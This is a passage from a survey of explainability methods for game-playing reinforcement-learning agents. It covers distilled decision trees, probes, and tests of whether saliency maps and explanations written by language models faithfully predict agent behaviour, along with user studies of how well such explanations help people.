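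The tree's predictions were much less reliable when games varied more. On Space Invaders games it had not seen, the tree predicted 99.5% of the agent's actions in the ordinary version, but only 65% when the game randomly replaced a quarter of the agent's choices with the agent's previous action. The high agreement in the ordinary version may therefore partly reflect how similar one game is to the next.

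Sieusahai and Guzdial also tested whether the agent uses the same features as the surrogate. They took the most important 10% of objects according to the surrogate, replaced their values with values from other states so that the surrogate's prediction changed as much as possible, and gave the altered state to the agent. The agent changed its action 72% of the time on average, ranging from 41% in Asterix to 95% in Ms. Pac-Man. This is better evidence than agreement alone, because they changed the agent's input and observed its response. But they did not compare the results with those from changing objects at random, and some agents may switch actions after almost any disturbance. For this test they also used a collection of 100 trees, which is harder to read than the single tree they offer as an explanation.

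Agreement with the agent can be a poor guide even to how well a copy plays. Bastani and colleagues constructed a small example in which one policy matches the teacher at every step but one and earns nothing, while another differs at almost every step and earns nearly the maximum. *ReShap* found something similar in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. A tree agreed with one agent in 78% of states but earned only 46% of its return. A simpler copy, based on weighted sums of the inputs, agreed in 73% of states but earned almost twice the agent's return, so it was clearly not an accurate description of the agent.

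Training a tree policy directly avoids the errors that come from copying a teacher policy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER's trees perform poorly when no tree can approximate the teacher well. Its alternative gives the agent extra actions that each test one feature, so that training produces a policy that is already a tree. Milani and colleagues object that this makes learning harder, which matters most in games where other agents already complicate it.

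### Whether anyone can read the result

A tree with 769 nodes is readable only in the sense that a person could follow any single path through it. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) try to measure readability without asking people. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a stand-in for the difficulty of working out one action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a stand-in for the difficulty of reading the whole policy. Before measuring, they rewrite every policy as plain Python code with each calculation on its own line. Otherwise a network could look simple because one short command can perform thousands of multiplications.

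The researchers produced about 40,000 small policies by imitating trained networks. When they measured readability by computing time, trees were more readable than neural networks, because choosing an action uses only one path through the tree. When they measured it by size, a small network could be more readable than a tree. No type of policy gave the best balance of readability and performance in every environment. A tree was best for Pong and a small network for LunarLander. None of the policies reached the score the researchers had set for solving Seaquest, where the input has 180 numbers.

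These measures take little compute and are consistent, but they ignore what the inputs mean. In *ReShap*, one rule for LunarLander is roughly to fire the main engine if the craft is falling quickly and not rotating much to one side. For Ms. Pac-Man, the inputs are 16 unnamed image features, and a typical rule is to take action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Both rules have the same form, but a player could learn something only from the first. The published trees are also cut down to three levels, while the reported scores come from the full trees.

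In a more direct test, participants see a state and the policy and say which action follows. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* both use this test. However, a participant could answer every question about feature 13 correctly by comparing numbers, without learning anything about how the agent plays Ms. Pac-Man.

Large decision trees can sometimes be pruned after training. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. The method counts how often each part of the tree is used during play, removes the least-used parts and plays the game again. If the average reward falls too far, the method restores those parts. In a version of LunarLander, a tree with 1,024 leaves averaged 237 points and one with 32 leaves averaged 206, though scores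 varied widely from game to game. In harder tasks, much of the loss in reward came before any pruning. The unpruned tree for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, earned 5,023 points, compared with the network's 8,898.

Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of leaves may not reflect how well people understand a tree. Their method could also be risky in games with opponents. A rarely used branch may contain the response to an unusual attack, and removing it would barely change the average reward until an opponent used that attack.

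Some researchers make only the agent's inputs readable. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) describes an agent for text adventures that stores what it learns as simple facts, such as "egg is interactable". A network with attention layers chooses the action, and the facts with the highest attention weights become the explanation. As with other attention maps, a high weight does not prove that the fact determined the choice. For longer explanations, the method looks for later steps that depended on an earlier one, then uses a language model trained on human games to keep the steps a human player would be likely to take. This should make the explanations sound more natural, but it does not test whether they reflect how the agent chose its actions.

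### Looking for concepts inside a network

A network may be too complicated to rewrite as rules, so researchers who study the network itself look for specific information in its activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. Their basic tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a concept from the activations.

For example, to find out whether the chaser's network represents the runner being behind the wall, a researcher could record the activations z in thousands of positions and label each position yes or no. The probe calculates

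score = w · z + b

where w contains one weight per unit and b is a constant. Training adjusts both so that the score is high when the answer is yes. If the probe also works on new positions, the information is present in the activations in a simple form.

That does not show that the network uses this information. To test whether it does, the researcher could intervene by adding a multiple of w to the activations, so that the network's internal state resembles one in which the runner is hidden, and letting the rest of the network run as normal. If the chaser's probability of going round the wall rises from 0.1 to 0.7, while an equally large change in a random direction raises it only to 0.12, the researcher has good evidence that this information affects the chaser's choice.

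McGrath and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to study a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing itself, without seeing any human games. They could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations. Many of these concepts became predictable around when the program's opening play was developing rapidly. The timing suggests a connection between the concepts and the play, but probes alone cannot establish one. The result also covers only concepts that the researchers thought to look for.

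Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people do not already have. They searched its activations for directions that involve few units, using complex positions chosen with the help of the program's training history. They kept only concepts that could be taught to another AI agent, which suggests that the concepts contain useful information, and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

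The concepts had no names, so the researchers turned each into a set of chess puzzles. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions and then did better on puzzles based on the same concepts. This is a demanding test because players who already understood the game extremely well had to learn something new from the explanation. But the sample was small, and the grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's general style as well as the particular concept.

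The method has other limits, some of which Schut and colleagues point out. It finds only concepts that correspond to a simple direction in the activations, and it explains each plan by a single concept, though a plan may combine several. AlphaZero chooses moves by searching ahead with its network, so a concept in the network is only part of the reason for a move. AlphaZero also evaluates positions on the assumption that both sides will play as well as possible, but a human player might reasonably prefer a different move against an opponent likely to make mistakes.

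### Editing the network

Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, tested their account of a network by changing its weights. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and other hazards. They worked out which internal features responded to which hazards, edited the weights by hand to make the agent blind to particular hazards, and then checked which hazards caused the edited agents to fail.

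This is a strong test because it checks a specific prediction. If the account is correct, an agent that cannot detect one hazard should run into that hazard more often and otherwise play as before. Johnson could delete beliefs that programmers had already labelled, but Hilton and colleagues had to find the relevant parts of the network themselves.

Their analysis also helped explain mistakes. One failure happened because an obstacle was briefly hidden from view. In other cases, the network responded as if it had detected a feature that was not on the screen, which made its state-value estimate inaccurate. These errors were too brief to affect the agent's actions, so nobody could have discovered them by watching it play.

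The results depended on CoinRun generating new levels automatically, and the approach may work less well on agents that train on a few fixed scenes. Agents are also harder to study this way than programs that answer one question at a time, because researchers often have to recreate the environment and the actions that led to a particular decision before they can examine it.

Later work has often used smaller networks to make the analysis manageable. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a post on the forum LessWrong, studies an agent that collects keys in a fixed order to reach a gem. The network has 5 convolutional (image-processing) layers instead of the usual 15. The post focuses on one network in one game in depth, and describes testing whether its results hold for other games and networks as the most important next step.

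## Do the explanations match what drives the agent?

This is easier to check for some of the four approaches than for others. A decision tree that controls the agent describes its behaviour faithfully, though the description may be very long. A program can check a counterfactual state by running the agent on it, and clips show actions the agent really took. Saliency maps are harder to check because nobody knows what the correct map of a trained network looks like. The same problem affects the reasons that people and language models add to any of these explanations.

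Researchers have tested explanations by editing the game, randomising the network, revealing the screen bit by bit and predicting what the agent will do in new states.

### How rarely researchers tested their claims

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen surveyed how researchers use saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps to support claims about agents, making 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the marked areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

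Those three claims held up. In Seaquest, visualisations suggested that an agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, and suffocation turned out to be its main cause of death. The other two claims were that agents had memorised their moves. When researchers put an extra pellet beside a Ms. Pac-Man agent's usual route, the agent ignored it. When they turned a triangular formation of aliens upside down in Space Invaders, the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. But three successes are weak evidence for the other 43 claims, and researchers may be less likely to publish a claim that has failed a test.

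Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the untested claims, including that the Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent and that the Breakout agent entered a "tunneling mode". Other claims were too vague to test. One paper reported that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has learned to recognise and what it does as a result. In Breakout, for example, one might claim that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore steers the ball there. If this claim is correct, moving the tunnel should also move the saliency and the agent's aim.

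### Editing the game

To test such predictions, researchers need a game they can change. *TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) presented new versions of Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. A researcher can pause the game, change any part of its state and let the agent continue. The program draws a new image from the edited state, so the agent sees a normal game screen. Blurring changes only the image, and can produce screens that the game never would. The new versions are not exact copies of the Atari games, but agents trained on the new Breakout and Amidar performed about as well as agents trained on the originals.

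Atrey and colleagues ran three experiments in Toybox, each with gradient, blur and object saliency maps. In the first, they shifted Breakout's bricks sideways, including the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about equally salient, but it became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency still did not follow the tunnel. The bright patch on the original map therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

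That experiment measured saliency rather than where the agent aimed, which Tosch and colleagues tested more directly with a different Breakout agent. For each brick in turn, they removed all the others in its column, so that a single hit would complete a tunnel, and recorded how long the agent took to hit it. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have done about equally well on both sides of the screen. This agent quickly hit the bricks in one central column, took longer to hit those in the next column and some at the upper left, and took about equally long to hit each of the rest. It sent the ball to much the same places however the bricks were arranged. This is good evidence that the agent was not aiming at tunnels, although other Breakout agents might.

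The second experiment concerned the score display in Amidar, which was often as salient as the agent's own character. Amidar plays out the same way every time, so the agent might have used the score to tell how far it had got along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 time steps.
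- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, typically because it died early. The resets and random numbers were especially harmful. Yet the saliency of the display stayed close to its usual pattern in all four cases. For object saliency maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.041 and 0.274. Even at the highest correlation, one change accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the other. The correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02 for blur maps and between 0.26 and 0.29 for gradient maps, which the paper reports for three of the four changes. The paper describes only one of the object saliency correlations as statistically significant, but three of the four are significant according to its own table, so the relationship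 is probably real but weak.

Changing the score display hurt the agent's play, so the agent did depend on it, as the maps indicated. But the maps did not show how the agent used the score or which changes would hurt its play most.

In the third experiment, Atrey and colleagues tested their impression that Amidar's enemies were more salient when they were close to the player, which would suggest that the agent watched for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, object saliency showed no consistent relationship with distance. In blur maps, all five enemies tended to be slightly more salient when they were closer (correlations of −0.19 to −0.32). But when the researchers changed the enemies' positions, this relationship largely disappeared. The original pattern may have come from something else about the moments when enemies were close, such as where in the maze they occurred.

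Tosch and colleagues concluded that agents trained to play Amidar had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies and might have memorised the enemies' paths instead. During training, the enemies had followed fixed loops. The researchers tested their agent with three other movement rules, including random turns and chasing the player on sight. When the enemies started close by, the agent at first did surprisingly well, but only because it used up its jumps, which let it pass over enemies. Without jumps, it died quickly under every rule except the fixed loops. An explanation such as "it turned left because an enemy was close" could therefore have fitted the agent's behaviour in every training game and still been false.

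Such experiments can also show that an agent is more capable than expected. When Tosch and colleagues launched the ball in Breakout at 72 different angles, the agent coped with most of them, including many it had probably never seen in training.

Editing the game is the most direct of these tests, because it changes the thing the claim is about. It has several limits:

- It needs a simulator that researchers can edit.
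- An edit can change more than they intend. For example, moving an enemy may also open or block a route.
- An agent with a memory may react to the sudden jump itself, because the new screen conflicts with what it saw a moment earlier.
- A failed prediction shows that a general claim is false, but not what the agent was doing instead.

### Randomising the network's layers

If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random ones should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this test for image classifiers in 2018. Researchers randomise the layers one by one, starting with the output layer and working backwards, and compare each new map with the original. A method that only outlined the objects on the screen would fail, because it would draw the same outlines for any network.

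In their benchmark of saliency maps, Huber and colleagues applied the test to occlusion, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, RISE, LIME and SARFA. They used 1,000 states from each of four games (Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout), with agents trained by the value-based method DQN. Randomising the network changed most of the maps considerably. The main exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomised. This is a serious fault because the output layer turns the network's internal activity into a choice of action.

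To find the cause, Huber and colleagues made two variants of the method. Replacing the blur with black circles hardly affected the result. Scoring only the change in the chosen action's value, instead of the changes for all actions, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

A small invented network with two units in its last hidden layer and two possible actions shows why. The chosen action's score is the first unit minus the second, and the other action's score is their sum. Blurring patch A lowers both units by 3, while blurring patch B lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1. Swapping the two actions' weights imitates randomising the output layer.

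| | Blur score before the swap | Blur score after | Fall in the chosen action's score before | Fall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 18 | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Patch B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The swap completely changes which patch matters to the chosen action, but the blur scores stay the same because they add up the squared changes for both actions. Random weights in a real network would not leave the scores exactly the same, but the sum would still mostly measure how strongly a patch disturbs the layer before the output, regardless of which action that favours. Puri and colleagues had already criticised the blur method for counting changes to every action, and this was the first computational evidence for their criticism.

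A map should at least pass this test, but passing shows only that the map depends on the network's weights, not that it marks what drives the agent. The result also depends on how researchers compare the maps. By one of the three similarity measures Huber and colleagues used, LIME's maps barely changed when they randomised the network. LIME divides the screen into the same regions each time, and this measure responds to the edges between them, so the result probably does not mean that LIME's maps are independent of the network's weights.

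### Revealing the most important pixels first

An insertion test checks whether the pixels that a map ranks highest really have the most effect on the agent. Huber and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. Hide the whole screen, either with black or with random pixels.
2. Reveal the 84 pixels that the map ranks highest, about 1.2% of the screen, and record the agent's output for the action it originally chose.
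3. Reveal the next 84 pixels and repeat until the whole screen is visible.
4. Plot the output at each step and measure the area under the curve. The sooner the output rises, the larger the area and the better the map.

A Q-value combines how good the state is with how good the action is, so they measured two outputs. They used the Q-value to test whether a map captured the agent's estimate of the state, and the advantage to test whether it captured the agent's reason for preferring the action.

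Different methods did best on the two measures. In Frostbite, with black pixels, occlusion scored 5.65 on the Q-value and SARFA scored 1.53. On the advantage, SARFA scored 1.22 and occlusion 0.59. The results differ because occlusion counts changes that affect every action's Q-value equally, while SARFA ignores them. Hiding the score display may cause such a change. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined marked the in-game score, but maps from all the other methods regularly did. A map that highlights the score may therefore correctly show what affects the agent's expected reward but mislead about why it chose a particular action.

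When the advantage was measured on a screen hidden by random pixels, maps made of random numbers beat every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders. The margins were tiny (0.40 against 0.38 for the best method in Frostbite, and 0.89 against 0.87 in Space Invaders), and scores varied far more than this from state to state, so the result doesn't show that random maps are better. But the methods did not detectably outperform chance on this measure, even though Huber and colleagues had chosen each method's settings by how well they did on a version of the same test.

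Huber and colleagues then changed how two of the methods hide parts of the screen. The table shows the effect on the advantage scores.

| Map | Frostbite, random pixels | Frostbite, black pixels | Space Invaders, random pixels | Space Invaders, black pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Occlusion with black patches | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | 0.66 | 0.16 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
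| SARFA with black patches | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| SARFA with blurred patches | 0.73 | 0.30 | 1.02 | 0.44 |

With grey or blurred patches, both methods beat the random maps on the random-pixel test. But their scores on the black-pixel test fell, and occlusion's dropped to chance. Each map therefore seems to show how the agent responds to one way of hiding information, not which information it uses in general.

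The low scores may be partly due to the insertion test. A screen that is mostly black or mostly noise is unlike anything the agent saw in training, and some agents gave a completely hidden screen a higher value than the real one. A low score could mean that the map is wrong or that the agent behaves strangely on such screens. Insertion tests are useful for comparing methods on the same agent, but they are weaker evidence about faithfulness than edits that produce valid game states.

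### Predicting what the agent will do

The tests that randomise layers or reveal pixels work only for maps. Researchers can test any type of explanation, including a written one, by checking whether it leads to correct predictions of the agent's behaviour in new states.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind for explanations written by language models. It uses Crafter, the survival game in which Admoni and colleagues tested written summaries. Kim and colleagues trained three agents with different rewards: one mainly seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one receives a penalty for attacking monsters. A good explanation has to describe the particular agent, because no one could tell which of these priorities an agent has from general knowledge of the game.

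The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a state and a question, such as why the agent makes a pickaxe instead of a sword or when it will sleep. The scoring has three steps:

1. A language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the state and the action that should follow.
2. A program makes each change and runs the agent.
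3. The score is the share of predictions that match what the agent does.

The language model writes the tests, but the agent's own behaviour determines which predictions are correct.

FAX, their method for producing better explanations, applies the same idea before the user sees the answer. A language model first drafts an explanation using four tools: Shapley-value scores, counterfactual states, a summary based on HIGHLIGHTS, and direct edits to the state. It then splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the agent. For example, if one claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the language model can remove the iron from the state and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. It keeps claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out or qualifies those it cannot settle.

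The table shows the average scores, from 0 to 1. A language model also rated how well each explanation was written.

| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the tools, without a language model | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model free to use the tools | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Language model using the tools in a fixed order | 0.17 | 0.99 |
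| The same, asked to reflect on its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX, which tests its claims on the agent | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The language model that never examined the agent wrote as fluently as any other, so fluency did not indicate faithfulness. Access to the tools improved predictions very little unless the language model also tested its claims. Kim and colleagues also compared revising identical drafts by testing their claims with revising them by asking the language model to reflect. The drafts revised by testing scored 0.22 higher and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios, while those revised by reflection scored no better than unrevised drafts. FAX also scored highest when a smaller language model wrote the predictions, although its score fell to 0.28 (the next best was 0.17).

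The score of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the statements in FAX's explanations are true. Each explanation has its own set of tests, so one with a few simple claims may get easier tests. FAX also checks its drafts with the same kind of state edits that the benchmark uses for scoring, so an explanation that includes the result of an edit could supply a correct prediction directly. Kim and colleagues discounted such copying in a separate test on medical, criminal-justice and credit data, but not in the Crafter score. They also did not compare FAX with a system that ran as many extra experiments without aiming them at particular claims.

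A language model may also predict the behaviour correctly without help from the explanation. In the separate test, a language model with no access to the programs it was explaining scored 0.74, higher than FAX's 0.70, apparently because it could predict what a sensible program would do. Kim and colleagues then retrained each program without its most important input. The language model's score fell because it still predicted that the program would use that input, while FAX's score stayed about the same.

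Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with this problem by having each predictor make its prediction twice, once without the explanation and once with it. They call their measure the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, meaning the explanation removed a quarter of the errors. A gain of zero means the explanation made no difference, and a negative gain means it misled the predictor.

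The Crafter benchmark doesn't test a predictor given the same edited states but no explanation, and that result could change what the benchmark's scores mean. If such a predictor scored 0.10, FAX's 0.46 would be a normalised gain of 0.40, but if it scored 0.40, the gain would be only 0.10. The other language-model explanations scored low, which suggests that the predictor would not do very well, but those scores come from different edited states.

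Mayne and colleagues studied how language models, rather than game agents, explain their own answers to yes-or-no questions. Across 18 models, the explanations produced gains of 0.11 to 0.37, but 5% to 15% of them led every predictor to the wrong answer. Explanations can therefore help on average even when a substantial number of them are misleading.

The choice of new cases matters too. Mayne and colleagues warn that changing one feature at a time can miss how features work together, while random edits can produce impossible cases. Cases very different from the original may test the predictor's other knowledge instead of the explanation. The researchers therefore used real records that differed from the original in at most two features. In a game, the equivalent would be recorded states close to the original one.

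Even a high gain cannot prove that an explanation gives the agent's real reason. For example, the explanation that a chaser tracks the runner would also predict the opening moves of a chaser that always goes right, unless a test included a runner on the left. Prediction therefore works best with test states chosen so that rival explanations predict different moves.

### The case for saliency maps

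Defenders of saliency maps can accept most of these results. Atrey and colleagues regard the maps as useful for exploration, and the three tested claims in their survey show how a visualisation can suggest something about an agent that an experiment then confirms. Beylier and colleagues made such experiments a standard part of their method. Their maps suggested that some Breakout agents depended on the bricks, and they confirmed this by changing the bricks' colour.

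They also applied the method to a simulated arm with 26 muscles that had to press whichever of four coloured buttons a screen indicated. The maps assigned more relevance to the arm's sense of its own position than to vision, which suggested that the agents had learned where the buttons were and no longer needed to look at them. The researchers then trained new agents with buttons that moved, and the maps for these agents assigned more relevance to the buttons. This fits their interpretation, but it mainly shows that different training produces different maps. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested the interpretation more directly.

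Another defence is that the critics tested weak methods. Atrey and colleagues used neither SARFA nor layer-wise relevance propagation, and the blur method becomes sensitive to the output layer when it scores only the chosen action. Huber and colleagues found that better ways of hiding information can also bring a method from below chance to above it.

These are good reasons to keep using the maps, but not to trust them without a test. No single way of hiding information worked well in all of the insertion tests, and users cannot tell from the map alone which one suits the agent. In a simulator, researchers could avoid this problem by removing an object from the game and redrawing the screen. The map would then record the results of valid experiments, much like those Debrief ran on its simulated pilot.

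Even when researchers use maps only to suggest hypotheses, they are unlikely to test possibilities that the maps don't suggest. The map of the Amidar score display could prompt someone to change the score, but the maps gave no reliable sign that the agent might have memorised the enemies' paths. Tosch and colleagues found signs of memorisation by changing how the enemies moved.

### Agents with known rules

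All these tests are indirect because nobody knows the true rule that a trained network follows. The most decisive test would use agents whose rules researchers know in full. The hint-pixel agents and the Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship partly meet this standard. Researchers knew one important fact about what each agent used, but not how it turned the rest of the screen into actions.

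A system with known workings must also be complicated enough to be a fair test. Maier and colleagues point out that explaining a short list of rules is too easy to reveal much about a method, while nobody can check an explanation of a large network. In an earlier study they describe, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor whose design was completely known. The results looked meaningful but did not recover how the processor was organised.

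Maier and colleagues have built a similar test object for saliency methods, a software version of the Atari 2600 console that lets a program calculate derivatives through every step. On all 64 games they tested, its memory and screen exactly matched those of an established emulator. Because the console's workings are known, the results of a saliency method can be checked against them. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick signal is zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number and a tiny change in the signal does not move it. A modified calculation that treats the position as continuous correctly marks only the edges of the cannon.

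This shows how a plausible method can give a completely false answer, but so far only for the console. Maier and colleagues have not yet used their system to rank saliency methods or to study a trained agent.

For agents, researchers could write a decision rule and set a network's weights by hand so that the network follows it exactly. Training the network to imitate the rule would not be enough, because it could learn a different rule that produces the same moves. Researchers could then build pairs of agents that behave identically in ordinary games for different reasons, such as the two chasers, and give them to people who do not know the rules. A faithful saliency map should mark the runner only for the first chaser. A search for counterfactual states should show that moving the runner changes only that chaser's action, and a written explanation should predict what each chaser does when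 the runner starts on the left.

The rules would have to become gradually harder, for instance by depending on memory, combinations of objects or the opponent's habits. An explanation method that failed on these agents would be hard to trust on any other, but even if it passed, it could still fail on a trained network, whose calculations may be much less orderly than those a person would design.

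## Do the explanations help people judge and predict an agent?

An explanation can correctly identify what drives an agent's behaviour and still be useless to people who misread it or cannot apply it to a new situation. Researchers test whether explanations help by comparing how well people perform tasks with and without them. The tasks include spotting a flawed agent, choosing the better of two agents, predicting an agent's next action and deciding when to rely on an agent. Some explanations have clearly helped people spot flaws and compare agents. The results for prediction are mixed, and few experiments have tested reliance directly.

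### Spotting a flawed agent

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, a flawed one that relied on hint pixels and a sound one that had learned to use the game itself. The students said which agent had the more robust strategy, then answered again after watching the same videos with saliency maps. The number who chose the sound agent rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%), and the number who chose the flawed one fell from 15 to 8. Before seeing the maps, 67.7% thought the flawed agent relied mainly on the ball, but afterwards 67.7% named the hint pixels.

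Every student saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice, so part of the improvement could have come from the second viewing. Practice can improve accuracy in such tasks. In Iyer and colleagues' Pac-Man experiment in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

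Olson and colleagues compared how well two separate groups of 30 people, none of them experts in machine learning, could tell a normal Space Invaders agent from one that could not see its own ship. The agents had similar scores, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching. Other flaws were too obvious for the experiment. For example, an agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half.

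Participants played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent and said which one was faulty and what it could not see. They then studied ten frames from each agent's game. Each frame appeared next to a counterfactual frame and a picture highlighting the changes. One group saw generated counterfactual frames, and the other saw the most similar recorded frames in which the agent had taken a different action. Participants noted which objects each agent seemed to use, saw a chart of their own answers, and judged the agents again.

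| | Generated frames | Nearest real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the faulty agent before the explanations | 57% | 63% |
| Identified it afterwards | 90% | 47% |
| Named the exact fault before the explanations | 0% | 0% |
| Named it afterwards | 60% | 17% |

Guessing both the agent and the fault would succeed 12.5% of the time. The real frames therefore helped few people, if any, and may have confused some, although the fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant. (One passage in the paper says that both types of frame improved identification, but its own table shows this fall.)

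Realism does not explain the difference. In a separate study, 30 people rated images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, the generated frames 4.00 and frames from a simplified version of the generator 1.93. But the real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, and sometimes showed the ship in a new position, which hid the fault. The agent also made some random moves while the researchers recorded its games, so some frames may have shown an action it did not prefer.

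This is good evidence that counterfactual states can reveal that an agent ignores an object. But the method was well suited to this fault, because the ship never moved in the flawed agent's generated frames. The researchers also chose a setting for this agent that made the changes easy to see. A subtler fault, such as misjudging what an opponent will do, might leave no such visible sign.

### Choosing the better agent

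Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS by asking people to choose the better of two Ms. Pac-Man agents. Huber and colleagues report that 40 people took part in the first experiment and 48 in the second, and that each person judged several types of summary. People chose correctly more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching randomly chosen moments or the first few moments of play. They chose correctly even more often with the diverse version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, especially when the two agents were close in ability.

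Huber and colleagues then tested whether adding saliency maps makes the clips more useful. They trained one Pac-Man agent with the normal reward, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. They divided 133 people into four groups, which saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or moments the agent was likely to reach, with or without saliency maps. Participants chose which agent in each pair should play on their behalf, with a small bonus for each correct choice. They also selected the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for correct objects and losing points for wrong ones.

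| Clips | Saliency maps | Chose the better agent | Score for selecting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely moments | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Likely moments | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first task, so people learned very little from likely moments alone. Better clips helped with both tasks, and adding maps to them made almost no difference. Adding maps to the likely moments may have helped people choose an agent, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.062). Their scores for selecting objects fell, but the researchers tested only for an improvement, so their analysis does not show whether the maps did harm.

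Most participants who saw the maps did not mention them when justifying their answers. Marks all over the screen meant that an agent had not yet learned what was important, but some people in pilot studies thought such an agent was good because it seemed to be considering more information. The maps led more people to write that the agents mainly used the area around Pac-Man, but that appears to be true of all three agents, so it could not help anyone choose between them.

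Counterfactual states may be more useful for comparing strategies. In a later Pac-Man study by Huber, Demmler and colleagues, their image-translation method did best at helping people identify each agent's strategy.

### Predicting the next action

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations of a StarCraft II agent on 120 people in four groups of 30. One group received short causal explanations, another received more detailed ones, a third received simpler explanations that named something the action was likely to increase, and the fourth received none. Participants watched five clips, and those with explanations could ask why the agent had taken an action or why it had not taken another. Then they watched eight new clips and chose from a short list what the agent would do next.

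A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who never made a prediction would score 8 out of 16. The group without explanations averaged 8.53 and the group with simple explanations 8.97. The group with detailed causal explanations averaged 10.20 and the group with short ones 10.90. Only the group with short causal explanations scored significantly higher than the groups with simple explanations and no explanations. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, people with short causal explanations were right 68% of the time, compared with 53% for people with no explanations.

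This agent was relatively easy to predict. It had only four types of action, and a program using the causal model predicted about 95% of its next actions. Four of the eight clips required participants to combine causes they had seen in different explanations, and they did only slightly worse on these. They had therefore learned something from the explanations that they could apply to new situations.

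Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, found no comparable gain. They built a small strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four areas each turn. They divided 124 people with no background in AI into four groups, which received saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Reward bars chart the separate Q-values that reward decomposition produces. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which area the agent would attack before seeing its choice and the explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

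People who received both types of explanation, saliency maps and reward bars, described the agent significantly better than people who received neither. The two types also helped people notice different things. Eight participants noticed that the agent expected penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The agent expected these penalties because it had attacked friends at random during training, and its estimates still included those losses. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the saliency maps.

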